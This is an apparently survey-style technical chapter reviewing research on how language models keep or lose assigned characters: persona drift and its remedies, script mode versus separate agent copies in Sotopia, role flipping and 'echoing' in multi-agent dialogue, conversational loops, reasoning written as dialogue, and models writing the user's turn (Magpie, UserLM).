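A description that loses influence can be repeated. Li and colleagues tried this by inserting the instruction again before some of the user's messages, and compared it with two ways of changing how the model generates text. Classifier-free guidance computes the next-token probabilities with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. Split-softmax, the researchers' own method, raises the share of attention going to the instruction from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share going to the rest of the text falls from 96% to 80%.

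All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and applying them more strongly lowered it further. The researchers therefore compared the methods at settings that reduced the score by similar amounts. Guidance worked very well in the first round but not in long conversations. Split-softmax kept the model closest to its instruction early on. Repetition did better in later rounds, but it filled up the space available for text. The comparison used only twenty pairs of instructions and one model. Strengthening attention helped, which gives some support to the attention explanation, although it might also counteract drift with a different cause.

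Reminders have since worked on much newer models. In *ContextEcho*, a reminder brought all 23 models closer to the Assistant's usual manner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other remedies, among them a group of methods that included repeating instructions, summarising the conversation and changing the model's attention. These improved instruction following over long texts by up to 79%, though that figure concerns instructions in general more than characters. The review also describes memory systems that retrieve facts about a character before each reply. One of these, by Deng and colleagues, keeps different kinds of knowledge about the character in separate stores and corrects them after failures. It made characters substantially more stable in long stories. According to the review, it was still unclear whether reminders work better at fixed intervals or when software detects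 drift.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave a model its character's description and a reminder at every step, and regenerated any reply in which it broke character, but many lines were still inconsistent. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play three kinds of people: a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning, and someone getting to know a stranger online.

The paper compares three kinds of training. Supervised training taught the model to imitate existing conversations written by Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. KTO trained the supervised model further on lines that the judge had marked as good or bad. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, also started from the supervised model, but had it write new conversations and used the judge's prompt-to-line score as the reward for each line. The table shows the resulting scores, where 1 means that every line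 agreed with the description.

| Role | Before training | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Casual chat | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the patient's role, PPO reduced the share of inconsistent lines from 34% to 10%. In casual chat, supervised training worked as well as PPO, probably because the Gemma and Mistral conversations used for it were already more consistent than Llama's own. Using a larger model did not make up for a lack of training in the patient's role. Without that training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.64 as a patient and Qwen3-32B scored 0.46, although both scored at least 0.94 in the other roles.

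The effect of conversation length also varied. When conversations ran to 60 lines instead of 10, the untrained model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 for the patient, hardly changed for the student, and rose from 0.49 to 0.71 in casual chat. After training with PPO, the patient's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.88.

These gains may be partly specific to the judge, since the same kind of score was used as both the training reward and the test. A model can also avoid contradictions by writing vague lines that would suit almost anyone. The researchers report that human ratings of the trained models supported the improvement, and the model did almost as well as before on a general test of following instructions. But GPT-4o mini gave the trained patient's conversations low marks for adapting to the partner (40%) and being informative (35%). Without ratings from before training, it is unclear whether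 the training caused the low marks.

### When a person would change

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted simulated patients to be stable because they tend to recover too easily. A model playing someone with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, which makes it useless for testing a counsellor. But training the model never to depart from the patient's description can make it unrealistic in another way.

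Henry, another of their patients, was a construction manager who hid his feelings behind jokes and considered talking about them a waste of time. He brushed the therapist's questions aside for four turns. In the fifth, he admitted he was afraid people would find out he was less in control than he pretended. The judge marked this line as inconsistent because Henry does not express emotions. But the therapist had instructions to push gently past superficial answers, and a reserved man could believably say something honest eventually. A model trained on this judge's scores would learn to keep Henry joking throughout the session.

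Abdulhai and colleagues call their own view of identity "narrow and static" and note that it may penalise justified changes. People change their minds and speak differently to different people. A simulated patient who suddenly recovers and one who slowly opens up both depart from their descriptions, and a score that compares single lines with a description cannot tell them apart.

A fairer standard would compare how much a character changes with how much real people change in the same situation. Blevins and colleagues could apply this standard to style because they had the human replies that the models replaced. Applying it to Henry would require transcripts of real patients who started out as guarded as he did, and a count of how many opened up by the fifth turn.

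## One model writing every part compared with separate copies

A researcher can generate a conversation between a guarded patient and a therapist in two ways. In script mode, one model is given both speakers' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation. In agents mode, a separate model instance plays each speaker and receives only what that speaker would know. These instances are often copies of one model with identical parameters, so they differ only in the text they receive.

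Suppose Ruth is selling the shop's old till and would accept as little as £60. Omar would pay up to £80. Neither knows the other's limit.

| | Script mode | Agents mode |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write a conversation between Ruth and Omar | Act as Ruth, or act as Omar |
| Private information in the call | Both limits | The limit of the person about to speak |
| What the model returns | All the lines | One line |
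| How the lines come together | The model writes them in one file | Software copies each line into the other speaker's file |

Let xₜ be line t, r Ruth's private information and o Omar's. Leaving out the setting, which both speakers know, the probability of a conversation of n lines is:

script mode: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, r, o)

agents mode: P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, sₜ)

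Here t runs from 1 to n, and sₜ is r if Ruth speaks line t and o if Omar does. In agents mode, Omar's limit can affect Ruth's words only through what he has already said, while in script mode it can affect even her first line.

In agents mode, a two-party chat template has only a user and an assistant, so software usually labels each copy's own lines as the assistant's and its partner's lines as the user's. A sentence from Ruth is then an assistant turn in her file and a user turn in Omar's. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out that post-training teaches models to treat users in a particular way, which can include flattering them. A developer can add a note explaining that the user is only passing on messages from another agent. Instead of labeling lines this way, software can put the dialogue so far into one user message as a transcript, but models have had less training in continuing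 a script than in answering messages.

### The 2024 comparison

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared both modes on Sotopia, a collection of 40 characters and 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over a chair or deciding who drives next on a road trip. Each character has a background, a personality and a secret, and gets a private goal for each scenario. The researchers used five pairs of characters per scenario, which gave 450 conversations for each model in each mode. The models were GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, which are now very old.

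In a third mode, called mindreaders, separate copies still took turns, but each copy's file included the other character's goal and secret. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The mindreaders, which have the same information as the scriptwriter but still write one line at a time, help explain why scripts score higher. Sharing the information closed most of the gap between agents and scripts for Mixtral (0.81 of 0.91 points) but only a third of it for GPT-3.5 (0.50 of 1.49), so for GPT-3.5 having a single writer must have mattered in some other way.

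Which factor mattered also depended on the task. When two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common, mindreaders did about as well as scripts. In bargaining, mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts, although they knew each other's target prices. Bargaining scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between agents. The agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

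Good bargaining sometimes ends without a sale, so a high rate of sales doesn't prove that the characters bargained well. If Omar would pay at most £50 and Ruth wants at least £60, they shouldn't make a deal. The two percentages show that scripted characters are far more agreeable, but not how many of the conversations should have ended in a sale.

Human judges found the scripts written by one model more natural than the conversations between separate copies. In the road trip script, the tired driver simply yawns and her friend notices. The separate copies more often wrote long, repetitive speeches, and asking them to be brief did not reliably help.

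The example prompt for agents mode in the paper's appendix hides the other character's goal and list of friends but includes his secret. If the actual prompts did the same, the agents knew more about each other than the paper's description implies, which makes the comparison a little less clean.

### How a script gives characters knowledge they lack

In one of the conversations about a common friend, Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party. Each has a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. If Donovan asked about his friends in random order, he would have a one in five chance of starting with Jacob, and would need three names on average to reach him. In the script, Donovan makes small talk and then, in his second line, asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob.

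Zhou and colleagues measured how far into a conversation the common friend's name first came up, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end. The average was 0.13 when one model scripted the whole conversation and 0.39 when separate agents talked to each other.

The name comes up so early because Benjamin's list is already in the model's context when it writes Donovan's line. The list can affect what any character says, as can the stage direction about Omar hiding the key. Such leaks are avoidable, since human playwrights know all their characters' secrets and can still write a character who doesn't know them. But script mode does nothing to prevent leaks, and a script in which the characters quickly find their friend is plausible.

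The resulting conversation also looks fine to anyone who hasn't seen the lists, because Donovan just seems lucky. This becomes a problem when developers use scripts as training data, as Zhou and colleagues did to see whether agents could learn from them. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,252 scripts for new scenarios, then trained the same model to produce each line from the speaker's own goal and the conversation so far.

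In this training, Donovan's question about Jacob appears with his own list of friends but without Benjamin's, so nothing in the input makes Jacob a better choice than the other four names. Such an example can at most teach a model to guess a name early. Training barely improved the agents' success at finding a common friend. In one conversation after training, Donovan asked about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knew.

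Training changed bargaining much more. The share of conversations ending in a sale rose from 30% to 93%, though the researchers think the agents had picked up the scripts' agreeable manner rather than negotiating skill. Training also shortened the agents' turns to about 15 words, and human judges no longer clearly preferred the scripts. The average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the scripts' 8.44. An average like this can hide that the agents learned a style of conversation but not how to look for information they don't have.

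Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers always report which mode they used. The paper on one earlier simulation didn't mention the mode, so they had to read its code to find out. Some developers now rule out script mode in their instructions. The prompt for generating customer support conversations in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the sentence "Do not script the full dialogue in one pass". One model plays the customer and another the support agent, and each writes its next turn only after the other has replied.

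### What newer models do

The gap in goal scores remained with GPT-4o, a later model than the two in the 2024 study. In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 50 new characters into the Sotopia scenarios. Their script mode was a dialogue agent that received both characters' profiles and goals, so it may be closer to mindreaders than to a single scriptwriter. They also built a system that had only one character's information. For each turn, it guessed what the partner believed, wanted and felt, wrote several possible replies, and chose the one that scored best for empathy, strategy and consistency.

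| Measure | Script | Agents | Agents that guess the partner's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, model judge (0 to 10) | 8.87 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| Keeping secrets, model judge (−10 to 0) | −2.33 | −1.77 | −1.01 |
| Goals, human raters (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| Keeping secrets, human raters (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.41 | 3.84 |

The model judge rated ordinary agents much worse than scripts at reaching their goals, and having agents guess their partner's state of mind closed more than half of the gap. The 22 human raters saw hardly any difference in how well goals were reached. They also thought scripts kept secrets slightly better than ordinary agents did, while the model judge rated ordinary agents higher. The raters preferred the scripts overall, choosing them 40.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the new system and 23.5% for ordinary agents.

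The scores for keeping secrets were mixed in the 2024 study too. Scripts scored slightly lower than agents when the model was GPT-3.5 and slightly higher when it was Mixtral. This may be because the score does not capture the main fault of scripts, which is that characters respond to secrets they haven't been told. In an example from Shangguan and colleagues, Kai keeps a secret by mentioning only "a personal situation", but Chen replies that family comes first, as if Kai had revealed it.

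A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, also did worse when information was split up in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026). In this test, models called directors, each with a view that the others normally cannot see, help another model, the builder, put together a structure. A single builder with all the information almost fully completed the 20 test structures. Communicating with other agents made the task markedly harder even when nothing was hidden, and hiding the views made it harder still. Sharing information likewise did not remove all of the disadvantage of separate copies for mindreaders in bargaining.

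Separate copies can still reveal secrets they have been told, even though they cannot use information they haven't been given. *SocialGym* (2026) tests models on a game in which citizens share a secret word and try to catch a player, the Chameleon, who doesn't know it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but players named it during the discussion in 70% of GPT-5-mini's games and 96% of GPT-4o's. One citizen said that "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" all pointed to rugby. A Chameleon who was caught guessed the word 63% of the time when somebody had named it, compared with 15% when nobody had.

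### Writing thirty turns at once

Script mode differs from agents mode in how much text the model writes per call, as well as in who knows what. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) studied the amount of text per call in conversations where no speaker had secrets. They had models continue 300 extracts from real meetings and debates, writing the next 30 turns for all the speakers. Some models wrote all 30 turns in one call, while others wrote one or five at a time. Every call included the conversation so far, so this was not agents mode.

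A judge model rated the speakers from 1 to 10 on how consistent and how collaborative they were. Its scores agreed with human raters' scores about as well as those raters agreed with one another.

| Who wrote the 30 turns | Turns per call | Consistent | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real speakers | – | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
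| GPT-5.1 | 30 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Real people interrupt, wander off the subject and avoid questions. The models' characters rarely did, and they almost never did when the whole conversation was written in one call. Scripts can therefore be too agreeable even when there is no secret to exploit. This may explain part of the 94% sales rate in the older experiment.

The researchers then listed ten kinds of awkward behaviour and asked the models to include them as often as the real speakers had. GPT-4.1's consistency score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time, but was still 9.3 when it wrote all 30 turns together. A model that writes a single turn cannot spread a few interruptions over the whole meeting, so it probably puts one of the listed behaviours into nearly every turn. In one of GPT-5.1's conversations, a professor kept correcting much the same misunderstanding.

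### Copies that change places

Early experiments with separate copies had trouble keeping them in their roles. In *CAMEL* (2023), one copy acts as a user who gives instructions and another as an assistant who carries them out. The software adds each instruction and its solution to the shared history before the user copy gives the next one. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reproduces the prompts. Both include "Never flip roles!", and the assistant's prompt also forbids it from giving instructions.

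*Under the Surface* (2024) describes a way to detect such flips from the labels in each message. In CAMEL, the user was supposed to write "Instruction:" and the assistant "Solution:". A user message with "Solution:" but not "Instruction:" counted as a flip, as did an assistant message with "Instruction:" but not "Solution:". Messages with neither label, often apologies or praise, counted as interruptions. The method misses flips in which the assistant starts giving orders under the label "Solution:".

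These flips probably happen because of how software usually joins the lines. Each copy writes its own lines under the assistant's label, so a copy that plays the user has to give instructions in a role where post-training has taught it to follow them.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured a broader version of the problem, called echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's identity. One agent acted for a customer and the other for a hotel, a car dealer or a supplier. Each had its own goals and tools, and they shared only their messages. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package of its own, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers counted echoing only in completed deals, which made up 93.2% of all conversations, so checking only whether a deal went through would miss every case they found.

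Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Across the three kinds of business, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, GPT-5 in 2–10% and GPT-4.1 in 5–13%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales and 17% of supply deals. Two Llama models had low rates, 11.5% for the smaller and 9.1% for the larger, so a weaker model is not necessarily more prone to echoing. GPT-4o also served as the judge, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of the 150 conversations they checked.

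Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. The researchers suggest that training data gives models more practice at speaking for a business, which fits the explanation based on the assistant's label. In a further test with a doctor and a patient, most models never echoed, but the smaller Llama echoed in 30% of conversations, a higher rate than in the sales conversations.

Reasoning before each reply lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and the rate hardly changed between low and high reasoning effort. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash.

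Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, late in conversations that usually ended before turn 10. This late onset resembles the drift of a single character. Conversations with echoing averaged 9.6 turns, compared with 8.7 for those without it. This doesn't show that echoing prolongs conversations, since a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to start echoing.

The most effective remedy was to make the agent state its role at the start of every reply, in a field that the software removed before passing the message on, so the model wrote each message directly after a reminder of whom it represented. Echoing fell to about 9%, but this figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Technical problems kept the researchers from testing the remedy on the Gemini models, one of which had the highest rate of all, so part of the apparent improvement comes from leaving them out. The models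 date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may be different for current ones.

### Conversations that go in circles

Two assistants can also get stuck replying to each other. *MARG* (2024) describes a system in which a leader and several workers, all language models, review scientific papers together. After finishing the task, the leader sometimes thanked the workers, the workers said "you're welcome", and the leader thanked them for their replies. These loops typically ended with the same messages going back and forth. The developers made the software detect duplicate messages and tell the agent not to send them again.

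Each reply in such a loop is reasonable on its own, because a polite answer is a likely continuation of thanks. After a few rounds, the repetition in the text makes another round the most likely continuation. A person would get bored or leave, but two assistants that have to answer every message can go on until the software stops them. In the experiments on bargaining and echoing, the agents had an explicit way to leave the conversation.

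*Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) examined 12 pairings of models in which one designed a small game and the other programmed it. In two pairings, Gemma 3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with DeepSeek-R1, a few topics dominated some of the conversations. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 also repeated topics far more than other pairings did. The study describes these as occasional breakdowns that do not show up in averages, and finds that they depend strongly on which models are paired.

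One model writing every part can produce the same kind of loop as two copies talking to each other. When Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on real meetings, its scores for consistency and collaboration came close to those of the real speakers, but its characters kept agreeing with one another in exchanges of little more than "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay".

### Reasoning that reads like a discussion

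Reasoning models sometimes write their private reasoning as if several people were solving the problem together. The model proposes an answer in one passage, objects to it in the next, and finds a compromise in a third. As in script mode, one model writes every voice and can use everything in the file for each. However, the voices have no labels or secrets, and nobody asked the model for a conversation.

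Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, collected models' reasoning text on 8,262 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and resolved disagreements. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. With the problem and the length of the text held constant, DeepSeek-R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers and 21.3 points more likely to contain changes of perspective.

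The judge estimated how many voices there were, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described each voice's expertise, and assigned every token to one of them. It found seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's attempt to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire. One kept suggesting livelier wording, while another objected that "deep-seated" was not in the original. The judge found only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's attempt at the same task.

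The researchers checked this method on 1,196 human debates with the speaker labels removed. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. These results are better than those from the earlier test of matching speakers by their lines, which were close to guessing, but debaters are easier to separate because they take opposing sides. Every debate also had several speakers, so the check does not show how often the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

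Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversational reasoning improves accuracy. They studied a small Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 how to reason, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. They picked a feature that becomes active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and steered the model with it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for instance by computing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

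Steering the surprise feature raised accuracy on the puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, raising accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than random features unrelated to conversation. This is good evidence that something about the surprise feature helps with these puzzles, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from a discussion between voices, because steering also made the model check its work and go back on mistakes more often. In a statistical analysis, these habits accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, but the rest includes the effects of any other changes that the researchers did not measure.

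Their training experiments compare dialogue with monologue more directly. When the researchers rewarded base models only for correct answers in the right format, the models questioned themselves and changed perspective more often, even though this training included no examples of dialogue. The researchers also trained small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written as either a conversation or a monologue, then rewarded them for correct answers. The models that started with conversations improved faster, particularly early in training. Both groups had practised reasoning, so the difference supports the idea that the conversational form itself is useful, at least for learning quickly. It does not show that these models would still be ahead after much longer training.

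## What assistant models write when given the user's turn

The software behind a chat assistant normally stops the model at the end of its answer, but researchers can let it continue. They keep the answer in the file, add the header that opens a user's turn, and run the same model again without telling it to play anyone. If Ruth, as the user, has asked about the lock and Omar, as the assistant, has said "No, sorry," the model then writes Ruth's next message.

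More often, developers who need a simulated user instruct an assistant model to act as one, so it writes the user's words under the assistant's header. The table shows these two procedures and two variations on the first.

| What the model has to write | What the file ends with |
|---|---|
| A user's first request | A user header, with no conversation before it |
| A reaction to an answer | A finished answer, then a user header |
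| The rest of a user's message | The first part of that message |
| A user's lines, on instruction | An instruction to act as a user, then an assistant header |

### Requests from an empty conversation

A post-trained model can write a user's first request when given only the header. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two post-trained Llama 3 models only the tokens that come before a user's first message. Each model wrote a request and ended the turn. The software then added the assistant's header, and the same model answered. Because sampling is random, repeating this produced different requests, 4 million in all. The smaller model wrote 3 million of them in about an hour and a half on a server with four graphics processors.

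More than half of the requests the larger model wrote were for information, and others were for creative writing, advice, plans or help with maths. Xu and colleagues trained a base Llama model on 300,000 of the resulting conversations. A judge model chose its answers over GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1% of the time, after a correction for length. Meta's own post-trained version scored 22.9%, and a model trained on 652,000 real conversations from WildChat scored 14.6%. The comparison with WildChat does not isolate the quality of the requests, because the answers in the two collections also came from different models.

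Xu and colleagues report that the method works even if developers masked the user's words in post-training. They suspect the models keep some memory of the requests they processed. The ability could also come from the base model's training, which included people's questions.

The method was less reliable later in a conversation. When Xu and colleagues added another user header after the first answer, the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user. The researchers dealt with this by adding an instruction about the model's role.

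### Reactions to an answer

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (April 2026), Shekkizhar and colleagues tested what 11 openly available models write when given the user's turn. The models were eight from the Qwen3.5 family (0.8 to 397 billion parameters), the two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered a question and then continued writing under a user header. The questions came from five datasets. GSM8K contains school maths problems, IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the two versions of GPQA contain science questions for experts.

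A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it referred to, reacted to or built on something specific in the exchange. Repeating the question, continuing the assistant's answer, writing out a plan and setting a new task counted as failures. GPT-5.4 mini judged the messages. AI researchers who could not see its verdicts agreed with it on 90.5% of a sample, compared with about 65% expected by chance (kappa = 0.726).

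The results still depended on the judge. In one set of ordinary conversations, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano accepted 43.0% of the user messages from gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted only 16.1%. Shekkizhar and colleagues switched to the stricter judge because it agreed better with people.

The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 family. GPQA Diamond is the smaller version of GPQA, and T is the temperature, where 0 means greedy decoding.

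| Parameters (billions) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K follow-ups, T = 0 | GSM8K follow-ups, T = 1 | GPQA Diamond follow-ups, T = 0 | GPQA Diamond follow-ups, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 19.7% |
| 27 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.5% | 35.9% |
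| 35 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| 122 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 397 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |

Accuracy rose with model size, but the follow-up rate on GSM8K never exceeded 1% with greedy decoding. Sampling raised the rates, but larger models still did not reliably produce more follow-ups. The 27-billion-parameter model did best on both datasets, and the smallest model beat several that were far better at maths.

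The follow-up rate at T = 1 estimates the total probability of a follow-up of any kind. For the 27-billion-parameter model, this was over a third after a GPQA Diamond answer, although greedy decoding produced a follow-up only 1.5% of the time. A follow-up can be worded in many ways, each of which may have a small probability, whereas an exact copy of the question has only one wording and is nearly certain to continue after the first few words. Greedy decoding will therefore often copy the question even if follow-ups are quite likely in total.

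Sampling did not help every model. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b wrote genuine follow-ups only 0.1% of the time at T = 1. The smaller gpt-oss model's follow-up rate reached 47% on GPQA Diamond.

### Copied questions and leaked reasoning

In one GSM8K problem, John arm-wrestles 20 people and beats 80% of them, and the model has to say how many he lost to. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 4, then copied the original question character for character under the user header.

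This was the usual failure for Qwen, but the other families failed in different ways. The table combines greedy results from all five datasets.

| What appeared in the user's turn | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer, copied or continued | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
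| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The gpt-oss models sometimes opened the analysis channel, which is meant for the assistant's private reasoning, and checked whether the answer was in the required format. GLM-4.7 often began to explain how it had planned the assistant's reply. But it could also write like a user. After the assistant wrote two cover letters, one supposedly concise, GLM-4.7 complained that the concise one was too long and asked for a shorter version.

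The definition of a follow-up excludes new tasks, although a real person whose maths problem has been solved might send another one. The models hardly ever did this, and counting new tasks as successes would add at most 1.4 percentage points to any model family's score.

The type of conversation mattered much more. Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups to 1% of IFBench answers and 2% of GPQA Diamond answers in one set of tests, but to 36.7% of conversations in HealthBench, a medical dataset. The test questions came with detailed instructions about the form of the answer, which may have made them look less like the start of a chat. Low rates on the five test datasets therefore do not show how well a model could continue an ordinary conversation.

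### Unfinished answers and added questions

If a model takes the answer into account when it writes the user's turn, changing the answer should change the user's message. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried two changes. In one, they removed the last quarter of the answer, or the last 25 tokens if that was more, which should give the user an obvious reason to reply. In the other, they added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of a complete answer. The table shows the share of genuine follow-ups.

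| Model | GSM8K, full answer | GSM8K, cut short | IFBench, unchanged | IFBench, question added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% | 24.2% | 1.3% | 25.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.0% | 55.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

After an answer that broke off in the middle of a step, GLM-4.7 wrote "Complete your answer," clearly responding to the assistant's text as a user would. Adding a question to the assistant's answer changed the wording of 99% of the model's messages but hardly increased genuine follow-ups. Text in the user's turn can therefore depend heavily on the answer without reading like a user's reaction to it.

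Qwen3.5-27B responded to neither change. The added question altered only 6.3% of its messages, presumably because it kept copying the original request. The two changes therefore support the measure more for gpt-oss and GLM than for Qwen. The paper also gives two different rates for gpt-oss-20b after complete GPQA Diamond answers, 1.0% in one table and 20.7% in another, so individual figures need some caution.

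### Interaction awareness or masked training

Shekkizhar and colleagues say their test measures "interaction awareness", meaning whether a model's parameters encode how the other person might react. A more modest explanation is that if post-training masked the loss on user messages, so that the model was never rewarded for predicting them, whatever it writes under the user header is a by-product of training for something else.

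The researchers consider three other explanations: that post-training used mostly single exchanges, that the end-of-turn token signals the end of the conversation, and that developers differ in what they put after a user header. They did not test masking, and they had no access to the developers' training data, so they could not compare models trained with and without masking.

*Magpie* is evidence against the simplest version of the masking explanation, which is that masking leaves a model unable to write anything sensible under a user header. Its models produced millions of usable requests. But these were first requests, which don't have to react to an answer. A model that copies the previous question might even be misapplying the same skill, by writing a suitable opening request when the conversation is already under way.

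The researchers' own training experiment is more informative. They expanded 200 hard maths problems into about 5,000 examples of collaboration, each about five turns long, and trained Qwen3.5-2B on them, counting only the assistant's turns in the loss. In a separate run, they used reinforcement learning to reward replies that improved the whole conversation. Neither method directly trained the model to write the user's words.

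| Version of Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K accuracy | IFBench follow-ups | GPQA Diamond follow-ups | HealthBench follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Trained on examples | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

Follow-ups on IFBench rose from 1% to 48% even though the user's tokens were still masked, so masking alone is not enough to keep follow-ups near zero. The kind of conversation in the training data evidently matters too, which supports the researchers' suggestion about single exchanges.

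The result doesn't establish awareness either. Training on longer conversations may have taught the model to anticipate users, or it may just have weakened a habit of starting afresh after every user header. The first method also lowered maths accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, so it changed a lot besides how the model writes the user's turn. Reinforcement learning avoided that loss but produced much smaller gains.

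A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same long conversations, include the user's tokens in the training loss for only one, and compare the follow-ups they write. If the copy trained on both sides wrote far more follow-ups, masking would explain much of the gap. The earlier experiments on masking made this kind of comparison but graded only the assistant's answers.

For now, the follow-up rate measures what a model writes by default under the user header. It is a weaker measure of what the model could predict, as the difference between greedy decoding and sampling shows. Shekkizhar and colleagues distinguish what a model writes from what it represents internally and claim to have measured only the first, though the word "awareness" suggests much more.

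### Models trained to write the user's words

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. They used WildChat, which has 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. Many were near-duplicates, including 81,196 that used the same template. After removing the near-duplicates, they used 343,951 conversations for training and others, from different users, for testing.

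GPT-4o summarised each conversation as a general aim without the details, because the researchers had found that a model given every detail repeats them all. The model being trained then learned to predict each user message from the aim and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last answer, it had to predict a special token that ends the conversation, so a conversation with three user messages gave four training examples. The two resulting models, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, started from base versions of Llama with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

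The first test measured perplexity on real users' words. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 when given the user's aim. The ordinary post-trained Llama of the same size had a perplexity of 36.3, so it was much worse at predicting what real users wrote.

Llama's untrained base version did slightly worse still, at 40.9, perhaps because it had not been trained on a chat template or on instructions about a user's aim. This result seems to conflict with the finding by Kang and colleagues that base models predict human replies well, but their models read a plain transcript with labels.

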